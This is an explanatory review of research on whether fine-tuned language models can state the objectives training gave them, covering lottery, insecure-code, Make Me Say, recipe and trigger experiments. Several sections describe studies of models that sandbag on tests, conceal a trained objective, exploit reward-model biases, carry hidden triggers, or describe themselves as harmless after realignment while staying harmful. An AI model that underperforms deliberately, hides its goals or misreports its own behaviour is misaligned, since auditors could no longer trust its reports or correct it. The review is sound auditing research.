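# How general objective awareness is in language models, and what the evidence supports

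## What it means for a model to know its trained objective

Developers can train a language model toward an objective without ever stating it, and some models can afterwards describe that objective in words. One often-repeated experiment, published by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025, uses lotteries. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated it on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained the model to choose gambles, such as a large reward at 50% odds, over smaller guaranteed rewards. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that the training examples don't label the risky option as risky. The experimenters then told the model that they had fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way, and asked it to describe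 that way in one word. The prompt included no lotteries or earlier choices. Models trained this way mostly answer with something like "risk-seeking".

Objective awareness is a model's ability to correctly state the objective that training pushed it toward, with no example or description of that objective in the prompt. Most experiments measure a broader ability, behavioural self-awareness, which is a model's ability to describe its learned behaviours without examples in the prompt. Both are forms of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses facts that are implicit in its training data but absent from the prompt.

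A model that can describe one of its habits, such as a liking for gambles, may not be able to describe its objective, which many habits may serve. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) questioned a model that had been trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and to conceal that aim. With an add-on built to draw out such admissions, the model described 16 of its 52 quirks but never stated that it was optimising for the score. A post on the forum LessWrong, *self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, similarly lists a model's knowledge of its learned objective separately from knowledge of its plans and of how it would react in a given situation.

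"Awareness" here implies nothing about consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness, a model's usable knowledge of its own circumstances, as something to test through behaviour, and distinguishes it from awareness in philosophy and psychology. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test suite for language models, defines awareness as the capacity to represent and use information about a target. A model that states its objective when asked is using information in this way.

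### How researchers give a model an objective

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or rewards. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) used both methods to teach a model to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of recipes. For training by example, the model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, a script replaced every banned ingredient with a substitute, and the model then learned to reproduce the edited recipes. For training by reward, the model wrote eight recipes per dish. Each recipe's score was the share of the five ingredients it left out, and training made higher-scoring recipes more likely. With either method, the share of dishes for which the model named none of the five as ingredients of its own recipe rose from 4% to about 90%.

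Agarwal, like Bozoukov and colleagues, trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The original layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with d rows and k columns. The adapted layer multiplies it by W + (α/r)BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α sets the scale. Training changes only A and B, so the number of trainable weights falls from dk to r(d + k). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank r of 1, it falls from about 16.8 million to 8,192.

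A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known behaviour or objective so that they can test methods on it. The lottery model is an example. Some model organisms have a trigger, which is a feature of the prompt that switches the learned behaviour on. For example, a lottery model might gamble when a certain phrase appears and play safe otherwise.

### Signal, behaviour, goal and report

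The phrase what a model "was trained to want" can conflate several things. In the lottery case, the training signal is the set of examples in which the gamble is the right answer. The trained objective, which those examples demonstrate, is to take the riskier lottery. The behaviour is what the model chooses after training. The learned goal is whatever the model now pursues, if it pursues anything. The self-report is what the model says about its behaviour or aims when asked.

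The training signal does not uniquely determine the goal. Suppose every training example offered a choice between a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $120, and rewarded the gamble. A model could choose correctly every time by seeking risk, by picking the option with the largest prize, or by maximising the average payout, which is $60 for the gamble. Other lotteries can distinguish these goals. Given a certain $100 or a 50% chance of $110, a model that maximises the average payout would take the $100, while the other two goals would still favour the gamble. If the gamble's prize were $90 instead, only a risk-seeking model would choose it.

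*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalizes this. Its "training-compatible goal set" contains every reward function under which the trained agent's actions maximize expected reward in all the situations it encountered during training. In the standard example, an agent playing the video game CoinRun was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level during training. The agent learned to go to the end of the level instead, and it ignored the coin when the coin was somewhere else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this can happen even when the designers have specified the reward perfectly.

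A model can correctly report what it was trained to do and still misdescribe its own goal. For example, a model trained to make risk-seeking lottery choices might learn to pick the biggest number. If it answered "risk-seeking", it would name its trained objective but misdescribe its goal. Experimenters would still mark the answer correct, because they know what behavior they demonstrated in training but have no comparable record of what goal the model learned. The wording of the question also matters. Bozoukov and colleagues asked the model how they had fine-tuned it, and also whether it prefers risk or safety. The first question is about past training and the second is about the model's current preferences, so an agent like the one in CoinRun could truthfully answer them differently.

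Good behaviour on the trained task can also hide what the model learned. Agarwal's reward-trained model kept the banned ingredients out of its own lists for 92% of dishes. But when asked what a professional chef would use, it named any of them for only 14% of dishes, down from 93% before training. The model seems to have learned a general rule against writing these words, more than a rule about which ingredients it should avoid in its own lists.

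A model's behaviour can also change without a matching change in its self-report. Wang and colleagues trained a lottery model to gamble or play safe depending on a trigger. It did so correctly on almost every unseen example, but scored below the untrained model on questions about whether it had such a trigger. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, separated self-report from behaviour using steering vectors, which are fixed directions added to a model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. They measured risk-taking in two gambling-style games and two questionnaires.

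Steering vectors built from descriptions of a risk-taker or a personality type shifted questionnaire answers beyond the range of random vectors in 31 of 40 tests, but shifted play in none of 40. Vectors built from the model's own choices shifted play in all 16 tests and barely changed the questionnaire answers. When the experimenters combined one vector of each kind with opposite signs, the model described itself one way and played the other in 69–89% of combinations, depending on the model. Fine-tuning on lotteries may well change both together, and the experiment covered only four models of seven or eight billion parameters, but in those models self-descriptions and play did not have to agree.

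### How far a claim can reach

"Models know their objectives" can mean anything from a result on one set of lotteries to a statement about every chatbot on the market. Each broader version of the claim needs additional evidence.

| What the claim covers | What evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| One task | Correct reports on questions unlike the training examples, next to the untrained model's answers to the same questions |
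| Repeated runs of that task | The spread of results over fresh training runs and reworded questions, failures included |
| Different kinds of behaviour | Several unlike tasks, with a separate rate for each and the same base model throughout |
| Different training methods | One objective taught in more than one way, with the same questions afterwards |
| Models trained not to tell | Model organisms whose hidden objective the testers know, plus models that hide nothing |
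| The real objectives of released models | Knowledge of the training that does not come from the model's own account |

Repetition is the easiest of these steps, but researchers often do too little of it. *Cross-context abduction*, a forum study of whether models infer the aim of their own fine-tuning, warns that its positive results have not yet had extensive checks for repeatability. Agarwal ran the main comparison three times but used one wording per type of question. For their smallest adapters, Bozoukov and colleagues give the score of the best layer in each task, which is fair evidence that the effect can occur but a poor guide to how often it would.

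Some trained behaviours are closer to objectives than others. Besides lotteries, Bozoukov and colleagues used insecure code and a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get its partner to say a secret word. Only the game has an aim that the model must pursue over several turns. Their main tests used a different model for each of the three tasks, so differences in scores might equally be due to the models rather than the tasks. Results can also vary within a single study. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models that had become harmful after fine-tuning described themselves as more harmful, and these descriptions shifted back after corrective training. The effect was strong in models fine-tuned on trivia, but weaker and less consistent in models fine-tuned on code.

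Training by reward needs its own test, because a model might learn something different from rewards than from example answers. *Cross-context abduction* simulated reinforcement learning with seven rounds of fine-tuning on answers in which more and more words began with a vowel. Those answers showed the model what to write, whereas a reward only scores what the model wrote itself. Agarwal's side-by-side design addresses this difference directly, though only for one small model and five ingredients.

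When a model trained to conceal its objective doesn't reveal it, the model may not know the objective or may have learned to withhold it. Testers can distinguish these cases only if they know the objective beforehand and can observe how training changes the model's answers. Anthropic did this with a model organism that has a hidden objective. At each training stage, they ran 100 independent rounds of automated questioning and counted how often the model revealed the objective.

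Released models are even harder to assess, because there is no known correct answer to check their statements against. A developer knows which examples and rewards were used, but those came in many stages and served many purposes, and CoinRun shows that even a complete record of the rewards would not settle which goal the model learned. Outsiders usually lack that record. A released model's statement that it aims to be helpful may be true and still be weak evidence of objective awareness, because the same statement appears in documents about AI assistants.

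### Why correct answers are not enough

If any fine-tuning on lotteries, whether toward risk or toward safety, made a model answer "risk-seeking", a test on risk-trained models alone would find every answer correct. The wording of the question also leaves roughly two sensible answers, because it mentions that the model was fine-tuned and that the fine-tuning concerned lotteries. An experiment therefore has to measure two error rates. The miss rate is the share of answers that fail to state the objective when the model has it. The false-report rate is the share that state the objective when the model does not have it, and measuring it requires safety-trained and untrained models as well as risk-trained ones.

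Agarwal's benchmark includes a measurement of false reports. One of its questions states that training has taught the model to avoid certain ingredients and asks which ones. The untrained model, for which the premise is false, named at least one of the five banned ingredients in 65% of its answers. Butter and sugar are easy guesses for anyone asked to name something a cook might avoid. A trained model with the same score would therefore have shown no knowledge of its training.

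False reports also limit how much an auditor can conclude from a single admission. Shenoy and colleagues applied their add-on to two models trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. These models claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, about twice the 15.8% rate for comparable models that misbehaved in other ways. If one audited model in ten were a sandbagger and each model gave one answer, about 19% of the sandbagging reports would be true. If half were sandbaggers, about 68% would be true. How much a report shows therefore depends on how common sandbagging is, which an auditor of released models seldom knows.

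A model with a low false-report rate could still be guessing its objective correctly. In the forum post *A Novel Emergence of Meta-Awareness in LLM Fine-Tuning*, a model fine-tuned to begin its successive lines with the letters of HELLO could describe the pattern, sometimes by the third line of its answer. By then it had already written lines beginning with H and E, and someone who knew nothing about the training could guess the rest of the word. Models trained on less common words did not describe the pattern, but they also needed more training to produce it, so the failure may have more than one cause.

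Which outsider the model has to beat depends on the claim. For objective awareness, it has to beat an outsider who sees only the prompt. For privileged access, meaning self-knowledge that an outside observer with the same information lacks, it has to beat one who has also studied its training data or its past behaviour. One easy check is the generic-subject control, which asks the same question about AI systems in general. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that answers to the generic question predicted a model's behaviour as well as its answers about itself did.

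Researchers disagree about whether the lottery result requires privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) holds that it does. Wang and colleagues propose a simpler explanation, that fine-tuning adds a nearly constant push toward the general concept of risk, which makes the model both pick gambles and describe itself as risky. If so, a model could report its objective correctly without using self-knowledge. It would still count as aware of its objective in the sense defined above, provided that its false reports are rare and the answer is hard to guess.

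Researchers can make a trained objective hard to guess by choosing it at random. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights on the attributes of each option. When asked for the weights, the models reported them accurately without seeing their own choices. An outsider with only the prompt could not have known the weights, though one who had read the training examples might have worked them out.

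## Fine-tuning experiments in which models describe what they learned

### From following descriptions to giving them

The lottery experiment reverses the design of an older one. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can act on a description it has seen only in training. They invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. Pangolin, for example, answers every question in German, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, with no examples of their answers. The test prompt then gave a chatbot's name and a question, and the model had to answer as that chatbot would, without the description in the prompt.

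The first attempt failed. After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved like the right chatbot in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% without fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the grading. When they used 300 paraphrases of each description instead, the score rose to 17%. The best model scored 9% in a harder version, where the prompt identified the chatbot only by an alias, such as its fictitious maker's name, so the model had to combine information from two documents.

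Berglund and colleagues also tested this by using a reward to train Meta's LLaMA-7B to write film reviews. Each review scored from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, with 10 extra points if it was in German. The prompt named Pangolin but didn't mention German. Models previously trained on documents about Pangolin found the bonus and reached an average reward of 9.16, while models trained on all the other documents never found it and levelled off at about 0.95. The Pangolin documents had changed what the models learned to pursue, although nobody had asked the models to state what the documents said.

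*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can state a fact that their training data only implies, whereas earlier work tested whether they act on a fact the data states. Each of its five tasks spreads clues across many training examples. In one task, as Wang and colleagues describe it, the examples give distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities, and the model must then name the city. In another, the examples are inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name, and the model must describe the function. Fine-tuned models sometimes succeeded where a model given the examples in its prompt failed.

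But the result depends on details of the training. When Wang and colleagues repeated these two tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B, a LoRA adapter on every layer produced almost no correct answers. An adapter on one well-chosen layer did well on the functions and had some success with the cities. The researchers suspect that the larger adapter overfitted, memorising the examples instead of learning what they had in common.

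Betley and colleagues then tested whether a model could infer its own behaviour. Other researchers tested whether a model can recognise which of the descriptions it has already read matches the behaviour it is being fine-tuned to show. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, the paper version of the forum study *Cross-context abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) first taught OpenAI's GPT-4o about three chatbots. One of them, Axolotl, uses words that begin with vowels. They then put the model through the seven rounds of vowel training without mentioning Axolotl, and after each round asked the model what its name was and how it behaved.

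From the third round on, GPT-4o called itself Axolotl more often than it used either of the other names. But the share of answers naming Axolotl peaked at round two, and from round six it was lower than before the vowel training began. This decline came as the model got better at using vowel words, with a sharp improvement at round four. Imran and colleagues suggest that later rounds may have made the model forget the chatbot descriptions, and they leave open whether the decline counts against their hypothesis. Results from the smaller GPT-4o mini did not support the hypothesis.

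A second, easier test put example answers in the prompt. GPT-4o recognised Pangolin from German answers at least 84% of the time, but it did not recognise either of the other two chatbots. It also called itself Pangolin 49% of the time when given no examples, so its success with Pangolin started from a high rate of unfounded answers. In both tests, the model only had to choose among three chatbots whose habits it had read about, which is easier than describing an objective that no document has described.

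### Three trained behaviours

The settings that Betley and colleagues introduced contain no such descriptions. Bozoukov and colleagues repeated all three and printed the questions they asked.

In the first setting, the lottery task, Wang and colleagues trained some models always to take the risky option and others always to take the safe one. Bozoukov and colleagues asked their risk-trained model about its preference and its fine-tuning, and also had it rate its risk predispositions from 0 to 100.

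In the second setting, the training examples are programs with security flaws, such as C code that leaks memory, and none teaches the model to describe itself. The questions, which also contain no code, ask whether the model writes secure or insecure code, whether its code is vulnerable, and how secure its code is on a scale from 0 to 100. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives "The code I write is insecure" as an example of what a model in the original experiments could state.

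The third setting is Make Me Say, a game played over a fixed number of conversational turns with a partner who doesn't know it is a game. The model has a secret word, "ring" in one version and "spring" in the other. It wins if it never says the word itself and its partner says it without working out what the secret word was. Afterwards, the model is asked which word it wants the user to say, and it has to answer indirectly by defining the word, describing a situation in which it would come up, or giving a film title that contains it. In another question, the model chooses from ten words. In another, it is told that the user said "Ring" and asked how it feels.

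Bozoukov and colleagues scored each setting by the share of responses they classified as self-aware, both for a rank-1 adapter on a single layer and for a larger adapter on all layers.

| Setting and model | What the model should report | Minimal adapter, best layer | Adapter on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices, Gemma-2-9B | It favours risk | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B | Its code is insecure | 0.85 | 0.82 |
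| Make Me Say, Gemma-2-27B | The word is "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Make Me Say, Gemma-2-27B | The word is "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Reports were least frequent in the game, the only setting with an objective in the strict sense. The larger adapter did noticeably better only in the game, and Bozoukov and colleagues attribute this to the game's greater behavioural and linguistic complexity.

This ordering is suggestive, but the scores are hard to compare. A model with no knowledge of its training could answer "risk or safety?" correctly half the time by guessing, and pick "ring" from the list of ten words one time in ten, but it would almost never guess the word when asked for a definition. A model that assumed its code was good would get the two-way question about security wrong every time. Bozoukov and colleagues don't report the untrained models' answers to these questions, a separate rate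 for each question, or what rating out of 100 counts as self-aware. In the nearest thing to a control, they steered a model with what it had learned from lotteries, and only 18–22% of its answers about code were self-aware. The code questions therefore don't seem to draw out the answer "insecure" by themselves.

The game questions have no such check, and they vary in difficulty. The question about feelings supplies the word, so it can show at most that the model likes hearing it. The film question may be easy to get right by accident when the word is "ring", because *The Lord of the Rings* is among the best-known films. A correct definition of "spring" is much better evidence.

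Even the hardest of these questions contains part of the answer. "What word do you want the user to say?" reveals that there is a word and that the model wants the user to say it, so the model only has to name the word. To show that a model can report the whole objective, an experimenter would have to ask something like "What are you trying to achieve in conversations?" and get back both the aim and the word. A rate of 0.66 on the narrower question is weak evidence of how often that would happen.

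### Objectives written as a formula

Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with random weights, which the previous section introduced, comes closer to a general test, because the objective is a quantity that the model's choices maximise. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created 100 fictitious decision-makers. Macbeth, for example, always chooses between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. Each option has five attributes, such as the natural light and ceiling height of a condo, and for each attribute the researchers drew a weight ω between −100 and +100 at random. The decision-maker takes whichever option has the larger total

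ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + ω₃x₃ + ω₄x₄ + ω₅x₅,

where each x is the option's normalised value on one attribute. With a weight of +80 on light and −40 on ceiling height, Macbeth would like bright condos with low ceilings.

The training data were 50 choices by each decision-maker, 5,000 in all, and never included the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make new choices and estimated from those choices which weights the models were using. The estimates matched the intended weights well, with a correlation of .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

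The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they used at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were .10 and −.01, which confirms that common sense was no help in guessing the weights. A correlation of .54 still leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained, so the models had a real but rough idea of what they were maximising.

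Some of that roughness came from how the models reported their weights. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models further on correct reports for half of the decision-makers and tested them on the other half. The correlation rose to .74 and .75. The extra training contained no information about the tested weights, so the models must already have held more information about them than they had been reporting. A low report rate, including the one in Make Me Say, may therefore understate what a model could report with practice. Practice also improved reports of preferences that nobody had trained into the models, with the correlation rising from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

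The prompts ask the model to imagine being Macbeth, so a correct report might describe a character the model has learned to play, which complicates calling it self-knowledge. Plunkett and colleagues also did not test whether the models find the weights through introspection, and they allow that training on the choices may have produced the correct reports as a side effect.

### Models that rate themselves as harmful

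In the experiments so far, the model reports something that its training examples demonstrated. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, studies a behaviour that the training examples did not demonstrate. It uses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects.

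The researchers used three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned one version of each size on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then realigned all six models by training them on the same questions with correct answers, or on coding tasks with secure solutions. Including the three original models, they had 15 models to compare.

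To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, such as insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice. They collected ten answers to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 grade them, and kept only the most harmful one. To measure self-assessment, they averaged the model's scores on four kinds of question. Three asked the model directly to choose between "harmless" and "harmful", place itself on a scale from 0 to 10, or rate how well a statement described it. For the fourth, indirect kind, they told the model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, then asked an unrelated question and recorded which language it used.

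Both measures run from 0 to 1. Averaged over the three sizes, the results were as follows.

| Models | Measured harmfulness | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, after training on wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Trivia, after realignment | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code, after training on insecure solutions | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Code, after realignment | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Over the 15 models, the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how the two measures order the models, was 0.79. This means that a model's places in the two orderings typically differ by about three. That is close agreement, but the 15 models are not independent evidence because they come from three base models and two datasets. A large part of the agreement could come simply from the difference between models before and after harmful training.

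The realigned trivia models are the exception, and the case a developer would most want to get right. Measured harmfulness averaged 0.07 before any fine-tuning and rose to 0.71 after training on wrong trivia. Realignment lowered it to 0.43, undoing 44% of the increase, while self-assessed harmfulness fell by 77%, to 0.14. The two scales are not calibrated against each other, and the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten answers, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.14 alone proves little. These scoring differences less easily explain why the two scores were close before realignment and far apart after it. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models, which stayed harmful while describing themselves as largely harmless.

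A developer who tried to repair these models and then asked them whether the repair had worked would have received a misleading answer. One possible reason, which Vaugrante and colleagues raise as a limitation, is that fine-tuning may shape self-descriptions directly, without the model inspecting its own behaviour. Training on correct answers could then restore the usual self-description of a helpful assistant faster than it restores the behaviour. The answers also depended on the form of the question, with the trivia models describing themselves as much more harmful when choosing between two words than when giving a number.

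A model that rates itself "harmful" is probably not reporting an objective. Training on wrong trivia rewards wrong answers, so a model reporting that objective would say it had learned to answer questions incorrectly. But researchers asked these models to rate their character, which was a side effect of the training, rather than to say what they had learned to do. The result is evidence of fairly broad behavioural self-awareness, since the models described conduct that their training examples never showed, but it is not evidence of objective awareness as defined here.

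Some of the ratings match the training more closely. Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as good to evil, honest to dishonest, and helpful to unhelpful. The largest trivia model gave itself its worst rating, 0.89, for being unhelpful and its mildest, 0.56, for being evil. This fits its training, since giving wrong answers is above all unhelpful. But the largest code model, which had learned to write insecure programs, rated itself worst for being evil, at 0.66, which is an odd description of that training.

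Early in the project, the researchers also asked the models open-ended questions about their goals. When asked what its mission would be if it had total agency, a trivia model might answer "Spread misinformation", which resembles what it had learned to do. Others answered that they would create chaos or accumulate personal power, which no training example had demonstrated. The answers about chaos and power are false as reports of the trained objective. They might still be true reports of a goal the model picked up during training, or they might be lines that suit a villain, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. The researchers found many of the open-ended answers too ambiguous to classify, so they switched to questions with fixed answer choices.

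### What three tasks can establish

Bozoukov and colleagues found that models reported what they had learned in all three settings tested. As evidence of how general the ability is, this is a sample of three, however many answers they collected in each setting. A thousand more answers about lotteries would give a more precise rate for the lottery model, but wouldn't show whether a model trained toward some other objective could report it.

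Suppose that models can report a share p of all the objectives that someone might train into them, and that an experimenter draws n of these objectives at random. The chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

pⁿ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/n).

For three successes in three tasks, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/3), or about 37%. Three out of three is thus compatible with an ability that fails on most objectives. Five out of five would raise the bound to 55%, and 14 out of 14 to 81%. Raising it to 95% would take 59 successes in 59 tasks, or 92 in 93.

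The count also depends on the threshold for success. All three settings pass if a model has to report its objective in more than half of its answers, though "spring" on the minimal adapter barely passes, at 0.56. At a threshold of 80%, the game fails, so the count falls to two out of three and the lower bound drops to about 14%.

All of this assumes that the three settings were drawn at random, but Betley and colleagues chose them, and later studies reused them. Wang and colleagues repeated the lottery experiment on another model, which shows that the result isn't limited to one model but doesn't add a new task. Two of the three behaviours can also be described in one word, "risky" and "insecure". Researchers have good reasons to start with such behaviours, since the answers are easy to grade. But an objective that takes a paragraph to explain may be much harder to report, and tasks picked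 for convenience don't show how many objectives are like that.

Plunkett and colleagues drew the weights at random, so their result extends to other weights on the same attributes. But the 100 kinds of decision came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a little selection by hand, and all are choices between two options with five numerical attributes. The same ability probably lets a model report both Macbeth's preferences in condos and Thor's in refrigerators. For a claim about objectives in general, the 100 decision-makers therefore count as something closer to one task than to 100. The formula's bound of 37% would apply only if the three objectives were drawn at random from a list fixed in advance, so it gives no bound for three that researchers selected.

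## Fine-tuning experiments in which the description fails

### Five ingredients and four questions

Researchers chose the tasks in which models described their training successfully, so the failures are a better guide to where the ability ends. In one clear failure, Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to leave five common ingredients out of recipes. Agarwal then asked the model four questions about each of 100 dishes that it had not met in training. The questions form four "tiers", each supposed to demand more than the one before.

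| Question | What the score counts | Untrained | Trained on examples | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: what would you put in this dish? | Dishes with none of the five ingredients | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Tier 2: what would a professional chef use? | Dishes with at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Tier 3: what would a chef use that you would avoid? | Banned ingredients named, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
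| Tier 4: training has taught you to avoid some ingredients; which? | Answers naming at least one of the five | 65% | 19% | 19% |

Tier 3 comes closest to testing objective awareness, because it doesn't mention training. The trained models did worse than the untrained one on both Tier 3 and Tier 4. The untrained model avoids nothing, so its 0.48 consists entirely of false reports. Training therefore removed a habit of guessing, although Agarwal describes it as eroding an ability the model already had.

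The trained models' scores are still very low. A perfect answer would often name fewer than five ingredients, since a traditional chef wouldn't put soy sauce in a Scandinavian salmon dish. But the untrained model listed at least one of the five as a chef's ingredient in 93% of dishes, so a model aware of its rule should average at least about one ingredient per dish.

A correct answer to Tier 3 contains the words that training discouraged. Even "I would avoid garlic" would have lowered the model's reward during training. A score near zero could therefore mean that the model doesn't know its rule, or that it avoids writing these words at all, as its Tier 2 answers suggest. A question the model can answer without those words, such as whether its recipes suit someone who avoids dairy, would help to distinguish these explanations.

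Training by reward preserved less reporting than training by example. Agarwal had expected the reverse, because the model would have to infer what the reward was for. Agarwal's explanation is that the example recipes still contained much ordinary cooking knowledge, whereas the reward depended only on whether five words were missing. The comparison is not exact, because the example training made three passes over 900 dishes and the reward training made one pass over 300.

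### Two attempts at a repair

Agarwal also ran a positive control, which checks that a test can detect an ability that is present. To the 900 recipes, Agarwal added 20 questions and answers in which the model names all five ingredients it avoids. The Tier 3 score stayed at 0.16. Compliance on Tier 1 fell from 90% to 78%, and Tier 4 rose from 19% to 43%.

The control therefore failed, which weakens the main result somewhat. If a model that has read its rule 20 times still scores 0.16, a low score on Tier 3 is poor evidence that a model lacks the information. The rise on Tier 4 suggests that the model learned something from the extra examples and showed more of it when the question mentioned its training. But 43% is still below the untrained model's 65%, and Agarwal ran the control only once.

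The other repair made the reward depend on context. Agarwal rewarded the model for leaving out the five ingredients when it was asked what it would use, and for including them when it was asked what a chef would use. The model never learned to do both. When one reward rose, the other tended to fall, with a correlation of about −0.85 between their averages over 25 training steps. In both runs, the model ended up using at least one of the banned ingredients in all but 3% of dishes.

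This model nonetheless had the highest Tier 3 score, 0.76, and matched the untrained model's 65% on Tier 4. It claimed to avoid these ingredients more often than any other model, yet it used them. The benchmark's reporting scores therefore mean little unless they are compared with the model's behaviour.

### Predicting a recipe or writing one

Another of Agarwal's results seems to contradict the failure. Agarwal asked the model which ingredients it would personally use in a dish, then compared the answer with the recipe it wrote. For the five ingredients tested, the answers were 87.8% accurate at predicting whether the recipe would omit each one. Always guessing the more common outcome for each ingredient, regardless of the dish, is 77.4% accurate, so the model's answers made 46% fewer errors than this baseline. They also beat the best probe, a small classifier trained to predict the omissions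 from the model's internal activations, which was 83.8% accurate. Agarwal concludes that the model still has access to its constraint and fails only at listing it on request.

That conclusion treats the answer as a report, but the answer looks more like the behaviour itself. The question is nearly the same as Tier 1, which the benchmark counts as behaviour. Recipes usually begin with an ingredient list, so a model that writes the same recipe twice will mostly give matching ingredients, whether or not it is aware of any rule. Agarwal acknowledges that much of the agreement may come from the dish alone, since an ingredient may be missing because the dish doesn't call for it. A report of the constraint would have to state something that holds across dishes, such as "I don't use garlic".

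The numbers also don't fit a model that had learned the rule. When simply asked for a recipe, the trained models left out all five ingredients for 94% and 96% of dishes, so they left out garlic at least that often. The model behind the 87.8% left out garlic in only 19% of cases. Agarwal doesn't identify that model, but one would expect a rate this low from the untrained model, or from the one trained with the failed context-dependent reward. If it was either of those, the 87.8% measures how well a model without the constraint predicts its own recipes, and it can't show that a trained constraint remains accessible.

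The failure on Tier 3 doesn't depend on this figure, and it recurred in all three runs of the main comparison. The evidence comes from one author's work on one small model in one domain, with one wording per tier. A program searched the answers for ingredient names, and no human checked the results. The failure shows that a model can reliably follow a rule and not state it when asked, but it doesn't show how common this is.

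### Behaviours that depend on a trigger

Other failures involve triggers. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to gamble when a trigger was present. It did so reliably, but scored below the untrained model when asked about the trigger. *Interim Research Report*, a forum post about the same experiments, describes the test as ten differently worded questions about whether the model had such a trigger, with the answer options in both orders. The untrained model and a control model for which the trigger and the gambling were unrelated both claimed to have a trigger more often than any of the models that had one.

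Betley and colleagues had found in the original experiment that models could sometimes report having a trigger. The post suggests that the difference could be due to luck in either experiment, a model too small to have the ability, or a programming error. A commenter suggested that training may have taught the model to deny having a trigger, because it learned to play safe whenever the trigger was absent, and admitting to a hidden trigger sounds unsafe.

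The researchers also ran a version that avoids this problem, in which the model behaves normally without the trigger. The triggered models now claimed to have a trigger more often than the control model did, but only as often as the untrained model. The experiment would have looked like a success if the triggered models had been compared only with the control. The researchers took this result to rule out a programming error, though not luck or model size. The triggered behaviour was also much less reliable in this version, so the models' failure to report a trigger is less surprising.

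The same Gemma model could report its taste for risk when it gambled unconditionally, so the trigger may explain the failure, but the questions also changed. The model can answer "Are you risky or safe?" by naming a trait, while "does your behaviour depend on something in the prompt?" requires it to connect a trait to a condition. If fine-tuning mainly pushes the model toward the concept of risk, as Wang and colleagues propose, it would help with the first question but not the second.

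*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that learn triggers for misbehaviour incidentally from their training data, without anyone planting them. A developer who doesn't know that such a trigger exists would have good reason to ask the model about it.

Nor do the training data have to contain a trigger for self-report to fail. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-14B on three datasets that made it misbehave beyond its training examples:

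- Confidently wrong answers to trivia questions, after which the model also gave false answers to other direct questions under certain system prompts.
- Recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison, after which it gave dangerous advice when a prompt touched on the sea.
- Former German place names, such as Danzig, in reply to numbers, after which it brought up German nationalism unprompted.

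Each of the three models answered 100 general questions about its own behaviour, five times per question. Without the adapter that Kutsyk and Zieliński built to get models to describe their behaviour, none did so correctly even once. Every example in the trivia and place-name datasets showed the behaviour, so the models did not also have to learn when to show it.

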